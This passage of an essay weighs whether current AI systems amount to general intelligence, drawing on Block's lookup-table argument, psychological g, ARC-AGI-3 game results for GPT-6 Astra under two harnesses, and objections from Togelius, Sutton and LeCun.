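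In another variation, the system runs the whole practice loop itself, from noticing that it can't do a task to updating its own weights. This is Nesov's linear algebra proposal, except that nobody tells the system to study. Because the system now acquires skills itself, the same objection no longer applies under the breadth standard.

| Standard | Three months, run by the developer | One hour, run by the developer | Run by the system itself |
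|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of performance | Nearly passes, but can't learn new tasks alone | Same | Passes if it retains what it learns |
| Learning efficiency | Fails | Depends on how much practice fits into the hour | Depends on how much practice it needs |
| Economic substitution | Passes where work changes slowly | Passes for most work that a developer can check | Passes for most work that the system can check |
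| Behaviour | Passes until the judge asks for something new | Passes unless the judge wants an immediate answer | Same, if the training is fast |

The system that trains itself has a much better claim to being called a general intelligence than the others, but it could learn only what it can practise and check, which excludes winning court cases. It would also have to correct its own weaknesses, which the research agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did badly.

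People also disagree about whether the system would need goals of its own. Chen and colleagues concede that current models act only when a user sets them a task, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked and would still have counted as intelligent. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* objected that a general intelligence plausibly has to form new goals when it meets a new situation. For office work, a system that only responds to requests is probably enough most of the time, though an assistant that never noticed questions its user hadn't asked would be less useful than a good human one.

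### Why schooling is different

People who would call the office system a general intelligence can point out that humans need training too. A surgeon spends more than a decade on lessons and exercises that other people designed, but we still attribute the intelligence to the surgeon, not the medical school. An adult who learns a new office task in two weeks also draws on decades of experience. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* makes this point about gamers, who pick up a new game quickly partly because they have spent years handling objects. If a system performs as well as people do across the same range of work, how it acquired its skills seems irrelevant. Chen and colleagues add that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, though their strengths differ.

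But a surgeon's training also helps with things that medical school never taught, such as getting by with a hospital's new scheduling software on the first morning. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence mostly without referring to this work. The common factor explains why exams are so informative about people, since a good result in one subject is evidence about the others. With the three-month system, a perfect score in bookkeeping would give a customer no evidence about how well it would do an unlisted task.

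This weakens the argument that we must judge people and machines by the same evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in another comment on Daily Nous, says we infer intelligence from behaviour and everything else we know about how somebody produced it. If a student gives a brilliant answer, it matters whether the student had a phone. The same exam result can justify different conclusions about a student and about a system that has rehearsed thousands of similar exams, although Chen and colleagues regard treating machines differently as bias in favour of humans.

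In an example from Quattrociocchi and colleagues, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But where the evidence was mixed, people frequently withheld judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. A test made up only of easy cases would not have shown this difference.

Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a published reply to the *Nature* comment. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas statistical prediction of tokens is a sufficient explanation of what language models do. To establish AGI, he says, researchers would need behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for. That standard is too strict, because a computer's program and weights fully account for everything it does. No computer could meet the standard,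 yet Vannacci says that he doesn't consider AGI impossible in principle. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it found a particular proof, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how a mathematician found one.

Another reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip affects how the office system is judged, because many people expect more from something called AGI than from an ordinary intelligent person.

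### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is an extreme case of skill supplied in advance. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it finds a stored conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and again prints the next line. The machine would pass an hour-long test of conversation, but all the intelligence would belong to the programmers.

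Maudlin uses this example against Chen and colleagues, and it shows that good answers aren't the same as intelligence. But nobody could build the machine. Even if each word had only ten sensible successors, there would be 10³⁰⁰ conversations of 300 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that holds a long and varied conversation must be doing something other than looking up replies. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence of intelligence even though it doesn't define it.

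Maudlin replies that the size of the table doesn't matter. Once we accept that an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour, we have to ask how small such a system could be, and he thinks language models show that one can fit in the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Block's example can't establish because language models don't store their conversations in a table.

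The office system can process an invoice it has never seen before, so it isn't a lookup table at the level of a single task. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before. Nobody takes this as a sign that pigeons have general intelligence. The three-month system is more like 5,000 well-trained pigeons than like Block's machine, because it generalises within each skill but not beyond it.

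The system's list of skills does resemble Block's table, because someone else has to add every entry. In a related thought experiment, John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, and Searle concludes that nothing in the room understands Chinese. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the intelligence is in the rulebook, where its author put it. Similarly, the ability to turn an unfamiliar task into a reliable skill belongs to the developer of the three-month system. If the system arranges its own training, the system has that ability. Who has it seems to matter more than whether the training takes three months or an hour.

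Critics also say that no finite list of skills can cover new situations. This is a good practical objection, because real work combines tasks, and 5,000 tasks make about 12.5 million pairs and 21 billion groups of three. No developer could train each combination, so the system would have to combine skills it had learned separately, which small models only sometimes learn to do. Taken literally, the objection is false, since Block's table is finite and covers every possible hour of conversation.

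Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the much stronger claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. One reason they give is that the world is non-ergodic, which roughly means that even a very long record of the past doesn't reveal how things will behave in future. But people manage in the same world with finite brains and limited experience, so a machine doesn't need a perfect model of the world, or of a human being, to manage about as well as they do.

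### Astra and the unfamiliar games

If the office system's weakness is tasks outside its list of trained skills, the natural test is to give a model a task nobody has trained it on. ARC-AGI-3 does this with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. The score depends on how much the agent completes and how few actions it needs, so it can't do well simply by trying everything.

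ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games, using two harnesses (the programs that connect a model to the game). With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter adds two OpenAI features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the record when it gets long. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

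| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The choice of harness mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. In these games, Astra's own notes were a poor substitute for its retained reasoning, which bears on the earlier question of whether notes can replace learning. The better score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

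OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed records. Chollet replied that software custom-made for the benchmark is off limits but general settings available to every customer are fair, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

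That's a sensible rule for judging a product, since a person playing one of these games doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. The Standard harness is still better for comparing models, because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement.

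ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public not selected for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could solve the games. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

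This is the best evidence so far against the view that such models are only collections of rehearsed tasks. Astra learned each game in one session, with no change to its weights, whereas the imagined office system would have needed three months. But counting actions measures only experience inside the game. Chollet's standard also includes earlier experience, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra may have practised. If it practised thousands, the result shows near transfer, from familiar puzzle games to new ones, and is far less impressive than if it had practised none.

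ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do but says it isn't claiming the model is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra hasn't done. Whether Astra meets the economic standard is also unsettled. The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work.

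### Do models fail at games they haven't seen?

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues claim nearly the opposite. When a language model plays a new game, they write in a passage quoted by Popular Science, "the result is almost certain failure". NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons. Agents trained by reinforcement learning become experts at one game and can fail if only the colours change. Programs that plan ahead need a fast and accurate simulator, which most video games don't provide. Language models are trained on text about games but few records of play, and their best-known successes relied on software built for each game.

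Two other tests from early 2026, both before Astra, supported the same conclusion. In *AI GameStore* (2026), the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of 100 games. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested models on Zork, a text adventure from 1977. They completed about 10% of it on average, and the best model completed about 20%, even though solutions to Zork have been on the internet for decades.

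Astra's result contradicts the claim as Togelius and colleagues worded it, since the ARC-AGI-3 games were new and the model solved nearly all of them. But it doesn't meet the challenge they propose, which is to play and win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no earlier training on them and no more playing time than a person would need. People in ARC Prize's tests attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or about ten minutes each. A commercial game can take tens of hours, often requires quick reactions to moving pictures, and may not have one clear way to win. Popular Science gives the example of *Red Dead Redemption*, where much of the point is to live as a morally troubled outlaw.

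Togelius and colleagues think models are so good at programming because it is another game, with clear rules, definite goals and immediate feedback from tests, and companies have trained their models to play it extremely well. If so, success at programming is weak evidence that models can do the rest of office work. But a model that can turn an unfamiliar problem into a programming problem may need fewer separately trained skills, at least where the problem has rules that a program can represent. In a separate experiment where it could run code, Astra wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, then others to handle fights and predict the guards' patrols.

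### Sutton's and LeCun's objections

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks the whole approach is wrong. The Indian Express reports that he has founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their surroundings. The lab's algorithms are supposed to learn in real time without storing or replaying data. Its long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Sutton says generative AI can't make real discoveries because its models are good only at imitating their training data and can't evaluate their own outputs.

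The charge of imitation fits pretraining better than it fits RLVR, which is a form of the learning from experience that Sutton helped invent. Astra's tools for the maze game included a program that compared its predictions with what happened, a basic way of evaluating its own work. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that earlier proofs of this kind came mostly from rapid search and recombination of existing techniques. That may be true, but it also describes much of human mathematics.

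Sutton also argues that a model should keep learning while it works. This objection applies fully to the three-month system but much less to the one that trains itself. The self-training system would learn from its own experience, but by storing it and practising on it repeatedly, which Sutton considers a weak method. If it could still learn a new job in an afternoon, an employer would hardly care how, but Chollet would, because he judges a learner by how much practice it needs.

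Yann LeCun shares Sutton's view that language models are a dead end, but his main objection is that text can't teach a system how the physical world works. He argues that a system needs to predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to plan. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different, and that language models can answer many such questions. They also think language already contains a great deal of knowledge about reality in compressed form. On whether intelligence requires a body, they note that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence.

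Another commenter on Daily Nous, Daniel Story, noticed a problem with this last reply. Chen and colleagues define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body. They can't use humans as the measure and then dismiss movement as a human peculiarity. Hawking had also spent his early life moving around. This matters little for the office system, whose 5,000 tasks happen on a screen. Astra's play shows that a language model can build a working model of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, though only in simple worlds with fixed rules. LeCun's objection is much stronger for a system that has to repair a boiler, which requires knowing how hard to turn the wrench as well as having a description of the pipes.
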